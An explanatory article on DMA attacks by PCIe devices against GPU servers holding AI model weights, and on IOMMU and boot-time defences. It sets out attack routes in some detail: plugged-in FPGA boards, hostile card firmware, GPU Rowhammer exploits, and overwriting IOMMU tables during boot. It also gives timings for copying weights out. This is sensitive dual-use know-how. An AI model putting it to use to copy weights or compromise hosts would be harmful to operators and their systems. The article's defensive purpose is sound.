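# DMA attacks from PCIe devices and IOMMU protection in GPU servers

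## How devices read and write memory, and what the IOMMU checks

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write a computer's memory without the processor handling each transfer. Network cards, storage drives and graphics processors (GPUs) depend on it, because a processor that had to copy every byte for a fast network card would have little time for anything else. But unless something stops it, a device with DMA can read or overwrite anything in memory, including the operating system.

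The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the hardware meant to stop DMA attacks. It sits in the processor, on the path between devices and memory, where it translates the addresses that devices use and blocks any request for memory that the operating system has not allowed that device to access. Intel's version is called VT-d, AMD's is AMD-Vi, and Arm's is the SMMU.

On a server that runs a large AI model, the data at risk include the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. A hostile or hijacked device could copy the weights, and whoever has them has the model. Software faults can also cause stray DMA. *rIOMMU* (Malka, Amit and colleagues, 2015) lists buggy drivers alongside rogue devices, because a driver (the part of the operating system that runs a particular device) can give a working device a wrong address. The same IOMMU check applies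 to DMA from rogue devices and to DMA misdirected by buggy drivers.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a fair example of a current GPU server. NVIDIA's introduction to the system lists two Intel Xeon processors sharing 2 TB of memory, expandable to 4 TB, and eight GPUs with 288 GB each, or 2.3 TB in all. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards connect the GPUs to other servers. Two BlueField-3 DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors and operating systems, carry storage and management traffic. The server has eight 3.84 TB NVMe solid-state drives for cached data and two smaller ones for booting. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port, lets an administrator manage the server remotely.

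PCI Express (PCIe) connects most of these components. It is a tree-shaped packet network. The root complex, at the top, is the part of the processor where PCIe links end and where the IOMMU sits. Devices are the leaves, and PCIe switches may sit between them and the root, forwarding packets much as network switches do. A server with two processors has a tree under each, and NVIDIA's recommended configuration for servers built on its HGX B300 board spreads the devices evenly across both. "The IOMMU" is therefore shorthand for several units. Even a desktop or laptop chip has more than one. Intel's datasheet for its Series 3 Core processors, for example, lists three.

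The location of PCIe switches in GPU servers has changed recently. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues) describes a cloud server with eight GPUs, four network cards and four separate PCIe switches, or two GPUs and one network card per switch if they are spread evenly. In the B300 generation, NVIDIA moved the switch into the network card. The ConnectX-8 card has 48 PCIe lanes and a built-in switch, and the GPU plugs into the card. The component that faces the outside network now also routes the GPU's PCIe traffic, which matters when deciding which devices to worry about.

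The GPUs have a second network among themselves, NVLink, with its own switch chips. It is separate from PCIe.

### Where the weights sit

Weights start as files on the server's own drives or on a networked storage server. When a program reads such a file in the ordinary way, the drive writes the data by DMA into the page cache, the part of host memory where Linux keeps copies of recently read files. The program then copies the data piece by piece into a pinned buffer, and the GPU fetches each piece by DMA into its own memory.

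Pinning keeps a region of memory at one physical address, so the operating system will neither move it nor swap it out to disk. When a program touches memory that is not present, the processor can pause the program, load the data and try again. Malka and colleagues explain that most systems cannot do this for a device, so the target of a DMA must be pinned in memory before the transfer begins.

During serving, the working copy stays in GPU memory. The page cache may well keep its copy, since Linux discards cached files only when it needs the memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes about 1 TB. The server described above could therefore hold one complete copy in host memory and another across its GPUs, in addition to the files on its drives.

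Weights also move between servers, usually by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which extends DMA over a network so that a card in one machine can read or write memory in another. A program first registers the memory region it will share. According to Lu and colleagues, that region can be in host memory or on a GPU, and the card keeps a table that maps each registered address to its location in memory. NVIDIA calls the GPU case GPUDirect RDMA.

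| Place | What it holds | How another device could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| NVMe drive | The weight files | Only by way of the drive, which must copy the data out |
| Host page cache | Whole files or large parts of them, often long after loading | By an address in host memory |
| Pinned host buffers | Pieces on their way to a GPU | By an address in host memory; the GPU already has permission |
| GPU memory | The working copy | Through the GPU's address window on PCIe, or over NVLink |
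| Network buffers, in host or GPU memory | Pieces moving between servers | By address; the network card already has permission |

### How a request finds its target

A device reads or writes memory by sending a PCIe memory request. The request packet contains its type (read or write), the address, the length, and the requester ID, which identifies the sender. A write request also contains the data to be written. The PCIe fabric uses the requester ID to deliver the reply to a read request.

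The requester ID is 16 bits long, with eight bits for the bus number, five for the device and three for the function. A function is one of several logical devices in the same piece of hardware. In NVIDIA's port list for the DGX B300, one DPU has its first port at 53:00.0, which means bus 53 in hexadecimal (83 in decimal), device 0, function 0. Its second port is at 53:00.1. Because the two ports have different IDs, the IOMMU can apply different rules to them even though they share a card.

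Every PCIe device has a few base address registers (BARs). At start-up, the firmware or the operating system writes the starting address of a range into each one, and requests for addresses in that range then go to the device. The processor uses these ranges to reach a device's control registers, and a GPU can also expose its own memory through one. Host memory occupies other ranges in the same address space.

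Host memory and PCIe devices share one address space, so a device can address either in the same way. Lu and colleagues describe a network card writing to a GPU with the same kind of request it would use for main memory, with only the address changed. A PCIe switch on the way compares that address with the address ranges of the devices below it. If one matches, the switch can send the request down that branch; otherwise the request goes up towards the root complex.

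### One transfer, step by step

The address a device puts in its request need not be a physical address. The Linux kernel's manual for driver writers, *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* (Miller, Henderson and Jelinek), distinguishes the addresses that programs use, the physical addresses of memory, and the addresses that devices use. When an IOMMU is in operation, devices use I/O virtual addresses (IOVAs), which don't identify a location in physical memory until the IOMMU translates them.

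Suppose the DPU at 53:00.0 is about to receive a 1,500-byte network packet, the usual Ethernet maximum, containing part of a weight file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has set aside a buffer at physical address 0x5c3a2000 (the prefix 0x marks hexadecimal). Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, and the last three hexadecimal digits of an address give the position within a page, so this buffer starts at the beginning of page 0x5c3a2.

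1. **The driver maps the buffer.** It passes the kernel the buffer's location, its size and the direction of the transfer. The kernel picks an unused IOVA, say 0xffe45000, and records in the device's IO page table that page 0xffe45 leads to page 0x5c3a2. The direction here is "from the device", so on hardware with separate permission bits the entry can allow writing only.

2. **The driver tells the device.** It puts 0xffe45000 into a ring, a circular list in memory that driver and device share. The device reads the ring by DMA too. Miller and colleagues class ring memory as a "consistent" mapping, which lasts from the driver's start to its end and allows both reading and writing. The packet buffer is a "streaming" mapping, meant for one transfer.

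3. **The packet arrives, and the device sends its request:** a write to 0xffe45000 from 53:00.0. The address falls in no other device's window, so the request travels up to the root complex.

4. **The IOMMU looks up the address.** It tries its cache first, the IOTLB, and on a first use finds nothing there. It then walks through tables in memory. In the Intel design that Malka and colleagues set out, the bus number picks an entry in a root table, here entry 83, which leads to a context table. The device and function numbers pick an entry there, here entry 0, and this leads to the top of the device's IO page table. (The DPU's second port would use entry 1 and could have quite different page tables.) The page table has four levels of up to 512 entries each. The IOMMU splits the 36 bits of the IOVA's page number into four indices of nine bits, which for 0xffe45 are 0, 3, 511 and 69. Writing T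 for the top table, the walk is T[0][3][511][69] = 0x5c3a2. The position within the page carries over unchanged, so the result is 0x5c3a2000.

5. **The IOMMU checks permission.** The entry allows writing, and the data go to memory. Had the device tried to read, or used an IOVA with no entry, the walk would have failed and the IOMMU would have blocked the request. Intel calls this a VT-d fault.

6. **The IOTLB keeps the result,** permission included, and later requests for the same page skip the walk. The saving is large. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* relays estimates from earlier experiments of about 330 nanoseconds for a lookup that misses the cache on some Intel processors. On a 200-gigabit link, a full-size packet arrives every 60 nanoseconds.

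7. **The driver unmaps the buffer.** The device signals that it has finished, and the driver asks the kernel to end the permission. The kernel deletes the page-table entry, then purges the translation from the IOTLB, and only then passes the packet on to the rest of the system. From that point a request for 0xffe45000 fails.

Malka and colleagues stress that the order in the last step matters. If the purge came first, a request arriving between the two operations could load the old entry back into the cache. The introduction to *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, by Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, puts the purge first, which would leave this gap.

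When a host gives a whole device to a virtual machine, the device uses addresses that the virtual machine treats as physical. The host maps the virtual machine's memory in advance and leaves the mappings in place. In Alibaba's system before its redesign, secure containers (lightweight virtual machines) had to pin practically all their memory to use RDMA, and Lu and colleagues report that this took 390 seconds for a container with 1.6 TB. The IOMMU prevents such a device from accessing the memory of the host or other customers' virtual machines. The device can still access everything mapped for it in its own virtual machine, which may include the page cache with the weights.

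### Domains, groups and modes

A domain is a set of mappings and permissions that the operating system applies to one or more devices. In the example, the page tables reached through 53:00.0 make up a domain. Rajapaksha and colleagues note that each device usually gets its own domain.

An IOMMU group is the smallest set of devices that the system can isolate from all others. The wiring determines these groups, unlike domains, which software chooses, and a group can contain more than one device. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, which covers the framework for handing devices to virtual machines and ordinary programs, explains that functions on one card may have a private path between them, or a bridge may pass traffic between the devices below it without sending it up to the IOMMU. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* adds the case of older PCI devices behind a bridge, which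 all appear under the bridge's requester ID, so the IOMMU cannot tell them apart. Because the system can't isolate devices within a group from each other, Linux allows only one owner at a time for the DMA of the whole group.

Linux has three main settings for devices that the host itself uses. Google's published copy of the kernel's configuration file defines them:

- In passthrough mode the IOMMU is on, but every address leads to itself and host devices reach physical memory without restriction. The DPU could simply send 0x5c3a2000, or any other address. An administrator who confirms only that the IOMMU is on has learned very little.
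- In strict mode the kernel purges the cached translation as part of unmapping, as in the steps above.
- In lazy mode the kernel lets the purges pile up and performs them in batches. This is faster, and it is the built-in default on x86, the family of Intel and AMD processors, though a boot option can override it.

### Limits of the check

The IOMMU controls access by whole pages. The packet in the example fills 1,500 bytes of a 4,096-byte page, but the mapping also gives the DPU access to the other 2,596 bytes, whatever the kernel keeps there. Rajapaksha and colleagues describe a page with a storage device's buffer in one half and a network card's in the other, where each device can access the other's data. IOMMUs also support pages of 2 MiB and 1 GiB, for which a single entry gives a device access to far more memory.

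The IOMMU caches translations in the IOTLB and reuses them without rereading the page tables. Until the kernel purges the cached entry, the IOMMU keeps translating 0xffe45000 to 0x5c3a2000, even if the kernel has already deleted the page table entry and put someone else's data in that page. Lazy mode allows these stale translations for a short time to improve speed. Some devices also keep their own cache of translations, so the device that the IOMMU is supposed to confine does part of the IOMMU's job.

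The IOMMU can check only the requests that reach it. If a network card and a GPU sit under the same PCIe switch and the card sends a request for an address in the GPU's window, the switch may deliver it directly, bypassing the root complex and the IOMMU. This is common in GPU servers, because designers put network cards and GPUs under a shared switch so that data can take this shorter path. NVLink traffic between GPUs does not pass through the root complex either.

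## What a hostile device can do when the IOMMU is off

With the IOMMU off, the DPU at 53:00.0 could read or write any page of the server's 2 TB of memory, not just its packet buffer at 0x5c3a2000. An attacker can use this access to steal the weights in the page cache and any passwords and encryption keys in memory, and to take control of the whole machine by modifying the kernel, which is in the same memory.

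An attacker can gain control of such a device by plugging in a board, taking over the firmware of a legitimate card in the server, or running a program that subverts a GPU. These methods have very different requirements.

| Route | What the attacker needs first | How the data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted board | Time alone with the server and a connector that carries PCIe | Over the board's own cable |
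| Hostile firmware on a legitimate card | A flaw in the firmware, or the means to install an update | Over the network, if the card has a port |
| Subverted GPU | Permission to run code on the GPU, and GPU memory in which bits can be made to flip | Through whatever network access the program has |

### A board plugged into the server

The best-known tool for the first route is PCILeech, free software that reads and writes another computer's memory through a PCIe board. Current boards are built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can define. The board plugs into a PCIe connector in the target and connects by cable, usually USB, to the attacker's own computer, which runs PCILeech. To read memory, PCILeech sends the FPGA an address, and the FPGA puts a read request for that address on the PCIe link. The root complex sends back the data, just as it would for a network card, and the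 FPGA passes it down the cable.

The attack needs no driver or other software on the target, because the root complex handles memory requests in hardware. The attacker doesn't need a login either.

*Public FPGA based DMA Attacking*, a 2017 talk by the developer Ulf Frisk, compared his new FPGA board with earlier boards built on the USB3380 chip. The main difference was address length. The USB3380 could send PCIe read requests only with 32-bit addresses, which cover 4 GB, or about 0.2% of the memory in a 2 TB server. To reach the rest, the attacker first had to plant a module in the target's kernel by writing to the memory the board could reach. An FPGA board sends 64-bit addresses, so it can read all of the memory without a kernel module. It was also more stable than the USB3380, which could lock up after a failed transfer.

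Neither money nor skill is much of a barrier to a DMA attack. Frisk's FPGA board cost $495 plus $66 for parts and read 75 MB/s, and Frisk stressed that users needed no knowledge of FPGAs. The USB3380 had been cheaper and faster, at $195 and 150 MB/s, but it had sold out. The PCILeech project now lists several boards with USB-C connections at 190 to 220 MB/s, one at 400 MB/s, and one that reaches 1,000 MB/s over Thunderbolt 3.

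Physical access is the main obstacle, as Frisk acknowledged. But PCIe is available through several kinds of connector. Frisk's slides show full-size slots, the small M.2 sockets that take solid-state drives, and Thunderbolt. NVMe drive bays also carry PCIe, and on many servers staff can swap those drives while the machine is running. Defenders therefore have to consider drive bays and spare M.2 sockets as well as empty slots, and everyone who handles the server before it reaches the rack.

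Investigators use the same hardware. PCILeech can save a machine's memory to a file, or present the live memory as a file that other programs can search, and a companion program, MemProcFS, can analyse it in a forensic mode. This is useful when the investigator suspects that an intruder controls the target's kernel, because the board can read memory without relying on the kernel. According to the project's page, though, PCILeech doesn't work if the operating system is using the IOMMU. A team that confines its devices properly will therefore need another way to capture memory after a break-in, and should choose one beforehand.

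### A legitimate card with hostile firmware

Network cards, drives and management controllers run their own firmware. An attacker who replaces that firmware or exploits a flaw in it gains control of a device that is already installed, so there is no new hardware for anyone to notice. If the flaw can be exploited over the network, the attacker doesn't need physical access. However, each model of card has different firmware, often with a signature check on updates, so the attacker must find a weakness in that particular model or steal a signing key.

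PCILeech's list of supported hardware includes HP's iLO, the baseboard management controller in HP servers, with its firmware patched to perform DMA. The attacker communicates with it over the network. It can use 64-bit addresses, so the 4 GB limit doesn't apply, but it reads only 1 MB/s. This shows that a management controller with modified firmware can read a server's memory, though one example from one manufacturer is weak evidence about firmware in general.

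In the DGX B300, the BlueField-3 DPUs look like better targets. They run operating systems that can have the usual software flaws, and they have both a network connection and a fast link to host memory.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. The weights come to 140 GB. At the 75 MB/s of Frisk's 2017 board, copying them takes

140,000 MB ÷ 75 MB/s ≈ 1,867 seconds, or about 31 minutes.

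For a 400 Gb/s network card, the relevant speed is that of its PCIe link, which typically has 16 lanes at 32 Gb/s each, or about 63 GB/s after encoding. Packet headers reduce this further, so real transfers are slightly slower than the last row below shows. The right-hand column gives the times for the trillion-parameter model from earlier, at one byte per parameter.

| Device | Speed | 140 GB | 1 TB |
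|---|---|---|---|
| Patched management controller | 1 MB/s | 39 hours | 11.6 days |
| FPGA board, 2017 | 75 MB/s | 31 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| Common current FPGA board | 190 MB/s | 12 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Fastest board on PCILeech's list | 1,000 MB/s | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 400 Gb/s network card | about 63 GB/s | just over 2 seconds | 16 seconds |

These times apply only if the attacker knows where the weights are in memory. Linux scatters a cached file across whatever physical pages are free, so the attacker must either read the kernel's records to find the pages in order or copy all of memory and reassemble the file later. Copying 2 TB takes nearly three hours at 190 MB/s. An attacker who can also write to memory can more easily plant code in the kernel that fetches the weight files by name. PCILeech supports this on Linux.

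The attacker also has to get the weights out of the building after reading them. An inserted board sends its data down a cable to a computer the attacker controls, so the copy never crosses the data centre's network and network monitoring won't detect it. The attacker then has to carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

A hijacked network card can read 140 GB in a few seconds, but it can't store that much and must send the data out over the network. If the operator caps the server's outbound traffic at 1 Gb/s, sending takes about 19 minutes. At 100 Mb/s it takes a little over three hours, which gives the operator a reasonable chance of noticing. The cap must be enforced somewhere other than the hijacked card, because a hostile DPU can ignore the network filters that operators often run on it.

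A drive with hostile firmware has no network port, but it could copy the weights into its own storage, where someone could retrieve them after the drive is removed. Protecting the weights therefore also depends on how old drives are disposed of.

### A GPU subverted by a user's program

In the last route, the attacker only has to run a program on the GPU, for example by submitting a job to a shared research cluster or breaking into a serving process. This requires no physical access or firmware changes.

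Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates with its own page tables. These tables are separate from the IOMMU's, and the driver keeps them in GPU memory. Each entry holds a physical page number and a short field called the aperture, which selects either GPU memory or host memory. Ordinary programs can't write to these entries. A program that could write to them could point the GPU at any address in the host.

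With Rowhammer, a program can change an entry without permission. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. When a program activates the same row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from cells in nearby rows and some of their bits flip. Chipmakers have added circuits that monitor for heavily used rows and refresh the rows near them, but researchers keep finding access patterns that bypass this protection.

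Hu, Brown and colleagues (*GDDRHammer*) and Wan, Guo and colleagues (*GeForge*) independently used such flips to take control of the host. Both teams presented their attacks at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

In GDDRHammer, the program arranges its memory so that the driver places one of the program's page tables in a row where a bit is known to flip. The flip changes the page number in one entry, so one of the program's addresses now leads to a second page table. The program can then edit that second table like ordinary data. It sets the aperture field to host memory, fills in an address, and reads or writes host memory at that address.

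Hu and colleagues tested 25 workstation cards. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards and on none of the eight newer Ada-generation cards. The 16 vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte tested, ranging from 233 to 4,051. Over 100 trials, the attack reached host memory in an average of 63.2 seconds.

Hu and colleagues timed only the last minute of an attack that would take hours on an unfamiliar machine. The attacker must first find a usable flip on the particular card, and only about 9% of flips fell where the attack could use them. At the average rate of 4.65 flips an hour, finding a usable one would take a little over two hours on average. The victim program in the trials also printed the address of its secret, which a real victim would not do.

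GeForge attacks the level above, the page directory, whose entries point to page tables. One flip there makes the GPU use a page table forged by the attacker. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on an RTX A6000. The demonstration on the RTX 3060 ended with a root shell, a command prompt with full control of the machine.

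Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPUThor* that both teams had the IOMMU off when they attacked the host. This matters because the forged entry makes the GPU send an ordinary PCIe request with an address the attacker chose, and a translating IOMMU would block that request unless the driver had already mapped the address for the GPU. Passthrough mode should leave the host as exposed as having the IOMMU off. *GPUThor* describes a disabled IOMMU as a common default on Ubuntu.

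Even with the IOMMU on, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) obtained a root shell by corrupting driver data that the GPU is allowed to write. The IOMMU also doesn't protect GPU memory from programs running on the GPU, because their reads of that memory never leave the card. GDDRHammer and GeForge both gain access to all of it, including any weights that another program has loaded there.

### Error correction and the larger GPUs

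NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer had been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. On these workstation cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. ECC is off by default because it uses about 6% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%, and it was off on the cards tested in GDDRHammer. Lin, Qu and colleagues had no way to turn it on for three of their four test cards, which they rented from a cloud provider.

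GPUThor produced far more bit flips than the earlier attacks, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. At that rate, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. On an RTX A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks (subdivisions of the memory chip) caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. It also caused one triple flip that ECC treated as a single flip and changed to another incorrect value.

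Both detected and undetected errors led to root access. After a detected error, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it. With the IOMMU off, an attacker can take over the host in less than 1 millisecond. The undetected triple flip doesn't interrupt the program, so Lin, Qu and colleagues could then use the GPUBreach method to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

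NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research, summarised NVIDIA's August notice for its members. According to the summary, NVIDIA advises operators to enable ECC, confirm that the IOMMU is enforcing isolation, and watch for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and memory rows that the GPU has retired. It also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host, but the triple-flip result supports only "substantially limit". Monitoring can be incomplete too, because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand of them.

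All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory. Large AI servers mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and no one has demonstrated these attacks on the A100 or H100. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, suggests that error correction inside HBM chips probably hides single flips, and warns that future attack patterns might flip several bits at once. Lin, Qu and colleagues found no flips on the one HBM card they tried, an A30, or on the A10, L4 or L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM.

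That is encouraging, but HBM isn't inherently immune to Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025), the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a GPU's graphics memory, cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 activations. Hu and colleagues measured around 11,000 for the GDDR6 on most of their cards. The laboratory equipment controlled the HBM2 chips directly, without a GPU in between, so the tests show that the memory is vulnerable but don't demonstrate a working attack on a server.

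### Which devices to suspect first

In a server like the DGX B300, the DPUs are the greatest concern, because an attacker can reach them over the network and send the weights out over the same connection. The ConnectX-8 cards come next. They run less software than a DPU, but they also carry the GPUs' PCIe traffic. The management controller is probably slow, judging by the HP example, but it has its own network port, and even at 1 MB/s an attacker who goes unnoticed for a day and a half can copy a 70-billion-parameter model.

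How much to distrust the GPUs depends on who runs code on them. On a machine that serves one model with the operator's own software, an attacker must first break into that software. On a shared cluster, every user already has the access that the third route requires, and cards with GDDR6 need particular care because of Rowhammer. HBM lowers that risk but doesn't protect against flaws in the GPU's firmware or driver.

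An operator who controls who enters the room and what happens to discarded parts can leave drives and empty connectors until last. They still need confining, because every one of these devices can reach the same host memory when the IOMMU is off. Exempting even one card for speed exposes the weights to whoever takes over that card.

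## Protecting memory before the operating system starts

The IOMMU is off when a server powers on, and unless the firmware turns it on, it stays off until the Linux kernel has started and built the IOMMU's tables. Devices can use DMA long before then. The model weights are not in memory yet, so an attacker targets code during boot. A card that alters the kernel as it loads gains control of the software that programs the IOMMU, which makes the administrator's settings ineffective.

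### From power-on to a running kernel

The processor first runs the board's firmware, which on most servers follows a standard called UEFI. The firmware initialises memory and then scans PCIe for devices. A device gets its bus number when the firmware first contacts it, and from then on it can send valid memory requests.

Those requests reach memory only if the bridges above the device forward them. Every port of a PCIe switch or root complex that leads to devices counts as a bridge and has a bus master enable bit that controls forwarding. Morgan and colleagues, who studied this period, found that firmware commonly sets the bit early for all devices, mainly for compatibility with operating systems that don't configure bridges themselves.

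The firmware then runs its drivers and the cards' option ROMs. An option ROM is a program stored on a card, for example to let the server boot over that card's network port. The IOMMU can't restrict an option ROM's memory access because the processor runs it. Secure Boot defends against malicious option ROMs by checking the signatures of boot software. But a hostile card that can write to memory by DMA can attack the server without an option ROM.

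Next the boot loader copies the kernel into memory. The firmware gives up control when the boot software calls the UEFI function ExitBootServices. The kernel builds its IOMMU tables, gives the IOMMU their address, and sets the bit that turns translation on.

| Stage | Memory without extra protection | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware initialises memory and scans PCIe | Open once a device has its number and the bridges forward requests | Protected memory regions, or bus mastering off |
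| Drivers and option ROMs run | Open | IOMMU tables built by the firmware |
| Boot loader loads the kernel | Open, with the kernel's code in memory | IOMMU tables built by the firmware |
| Firmware hands over | Open, often even if the firmware had protected it until then | Bus mastering off on all bridges |
| Kernel builds its tables | Open, including the tables themselves | Bus mastering off on all bridges |
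| Kernel turns translation on | Closed, if the tables are intact and don't allow passthrough | |

### An attack on the IOMMU's own tables

The kernel keeps the IOMMU's tables in ordinary memory, and a device that can write there before translation starts can change its own permissions. Morgan and colleagues published a working attack of this kind in 2018. They attacked a Dell Precision T1700 workstation with an Intel i7-4770, running Linux 4.3.4 with Intel IOMMU support. They first imitated the device's writes with a small hypervisor running underneath Linux. After that worked, they built a real malicious device from a Xilinx ML605 FPGA board.

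Early in boot, the device writes a false context table to an unused page of memory, with every entry set to passthrough. After Linux writes its root table, the device overwrites the entry for its own bus (entry 83 for the DPU at 53:00.0) to point to the false table. It has only a short time to do this, so it repeats the write until the IOMMU is enabled. The IOMMU then uses the altered table and lets the device access all of memory.

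The FPGA board could now write to kernel memory while the IOMMU was running. Morgan and colleagues showed this by changing a system call so that any program using it gained root privileges.

The attacker needs to know where the root table will be. On the test machine, its address stayed the same at every boot as long as the hardware, firmware and kernel didn't change. Morgan and colleagues considered the address harder to learn for customised machines. But a GPU cluster may have hundreds of identical servers, and an attacker who has studied one probably knows the layout of the rest. The experiment used one workstation with firmware from 2013, so it doesn't establish how reliably the attack would work on a current server.

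A hijacked card may be detectable because its driver will probably fail. The driver still gives the card translated addresses such as 0xffe45000, but the IOMMU now treats them as physical addresses, so the card's normal transfers go to the wrong place. A card that stops working after a restart is therefore worth investigating. Morgan and colleagues warn that an attacker can avoid this symptom by altering the firmware's list of reserved memory to make Linux use untranslated addresses for the card.

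One proposed defense is for firmware to leave bus mastering off on the bridges until it is needed. Another is for the kernel to build its IOMMU tables in memory that the hardware already shields from devices. The second isn't enough on its own, because a device could still alter the firmware or the kernel earlier in the boot.

### Turning protection on in the firmware

Intel's processors can shield memory before any IOMMU tables exist, using two protected regions, one below 4 GiB and one above, that no device can access. *A Tour Beyond BIOS*, by Yao, Zimmer and Zeng, describes how Intel's open-source firmware uses them. The firmware sets aside one block of memory for DMA and protects everything below and above it. Firmware Security's *Intel patch for UEFI pre-memory DMA protection in PEI* (2017) gives the purpose as protecting memory as soon as it is initialised. The regions apply to all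 devices, so devices can still read and change each other's data in the shared block.

Later in the boot, the firmware builds proper IOMMU tables, turns translation on, and only then removes the protected regions. Each device starts with no access, and the firmware maps and unmaps its buffers much as Linux does. Updating the tables adds little to boot time. Yao and colleagues counted 895 updates while a test machine booted Windows, averaging one to two microseconds each, or about two milliseconds in total.

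Keeping existing drivers working is harder. The discussion *Configure early boot DMA protection with IOMMU* describes how USB devices and disks stopped working when a developer of the open-source firmware coreboot blocked DMA to all usable memory. Their drivers first had to be changed to request buffers that DMA was allowed to access. Intel's code lets a board maker put devices with old drivers on an exception list, which gives those devices access to all of memory. Yao and colleagues advise against using the list on new platforms.

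The firmware's DMA protection setting may also cover only some connectors. *Direct Memory Access Attacks* (2020), by the firmware security firm Eclypsium, describes tests on HP laptops. Eclypsium replaced the wireless card in a ProBook 640 G4 with an FPGA board and gained control during boot, although VT-d was on and HP's Sure Start feature had verified the firmware. HP then released an update for newer models. On an updated EliteBook 840 G6 with protection set to "Thunderbolt only", Eclypsium could still run its own code through the internal NVMe slot. When the setting also covered PCIe expansion cards, every attempted read failed. Almost all the devices in a GPU server are internal, so a setting that protects only external ports would leave them unconfined.

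### The gap at hand-over

Firmware that confines devices well may still turn the IOMMU off just before the kernel takes over, because an operating system without IOMMU support would otherwise have its devices blocked. Yao and colleagues list turning it off as the default in Intel's code. Leaving translation on doesn't fully solve the problem with Linux, because its Intel driver normally turns off any translation already running before it installs its own tables.

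Linux can block DMA during this gap by clearing the bus master bit on every bridge before the hand-over and setting it again once the IOMMU is ready. Garrett (2019) proposed the change in *Allow disabling PCI busmastering on bridges during boot*, and the version merged into Linux uses the boot option `efi=disable_early_pci_dma`. The bridges must block the DMA because a malicious device can ignore its own bit. This would stop the device in Morgan and colleagues' attack from reaching the root table while Linux builds it, but it doesn't protect the earlier stages.

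The option can also stop a server from booting. Biesheuvel, who maintains the kernel's UEFI code, warned that firmware drivers may still expect DMA to work while they shut down, and may hang when it doesn't. On 64-bit Arm machines, a resulting error could crash the kernel as it starts. A later fix moved the step earlier, because disconnecting the devices could change the firmware's memory map and make the hand-over fail. The kernel's help text, reproduced in the LKDDb database, says not to enable the option without testing. Operators should test it on one server of each model, with all its cards installed.

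### When the firmware's report is wrong

Firmware can set an opt-in flag in the table that describes Intel's IOMMUs to the operating system. The Linux patch *Add capability for pre-boot DMA protection* (2022) treats the flag as a sign that the firmware protected memory before boot. The kernel cannot verify this because it has no record of the earlier stages.

Some firmware indicated that DMA protection was active but failed to set up and enable the IOMMU early in the boot, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), also numbered VU#382314. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games, a video game company, discovered the flaw while looking for players who cheat with DMA boards, and it became public in December 2025. In Riot's announcement, Al-Sharifi adds that the firmware's settings menu also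 showed the protection as enabled.

| Maker | Identifier | Platforms the maker named to CERT/CC | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | 13 Intel chipsets, from Z490 to W790 | Update, then set IOMMU DMA Protection to "Enable with Full Protection" |
| Gigabyte | CVE-2025-14302 | Intel 600, 700 and 800 series; AMD 600 and 800 series; TRX50 | Update |
| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | None | Update, through MSI's advisory |
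| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | None | Update, through ASRock's advisory |

CERT/CC's note doesn't identify any server board as affected, but people do build multi-GPU machines on W790 and TRX50, which are workstation platforms. Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers, said the ASUS and Gigabyte flaws didn't affect its firmware, but its status for the other two flaws is unknown. The note lists Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo as unknown for all four and doesn't list NVIDIA. ASUS and Gigabyte also sell GPU servers, but neither company's statement mentions them. CERT/CC last revised the note on 22 December 2025, so a buyer needs a direct answer from the vendor.

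Even an accurate opt-in flag adds little protection on most servers. Code in Tian's Linux patch *iommu/vt-d* (2026) shows that the flag forces the IOMMU on only if the machine has an external-facing PCIe port. When the flag turns on an IOMMU that would otherwise be off, Linux restricts DMA only for the devices it marks as untrusted and leaves the rest in passthrough.

A newer flag has the opposite effect, letting firmware instruct the operating system to keep DMA translation off. Tian's June 2026 patch gives this flag priority over any option the administrator sets, and Baolu Lu (2026) queued the change for Linux 7.3 in July. If translation won't turn on, the cause may therefore be in the firmware settings or the kernel's.

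### What measured boot adds

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash in a security chip called the TPM. An operator can then withhold the key to the weights until the hashes match the expected values. But a hash describes the code only at the moment of measurement. The patent text *Secure hardware initialization* points out that a device with DMA could attack the code that does the measuring. The device could also change a program after it is measured, and the server would still present the right hashes and receive the key.

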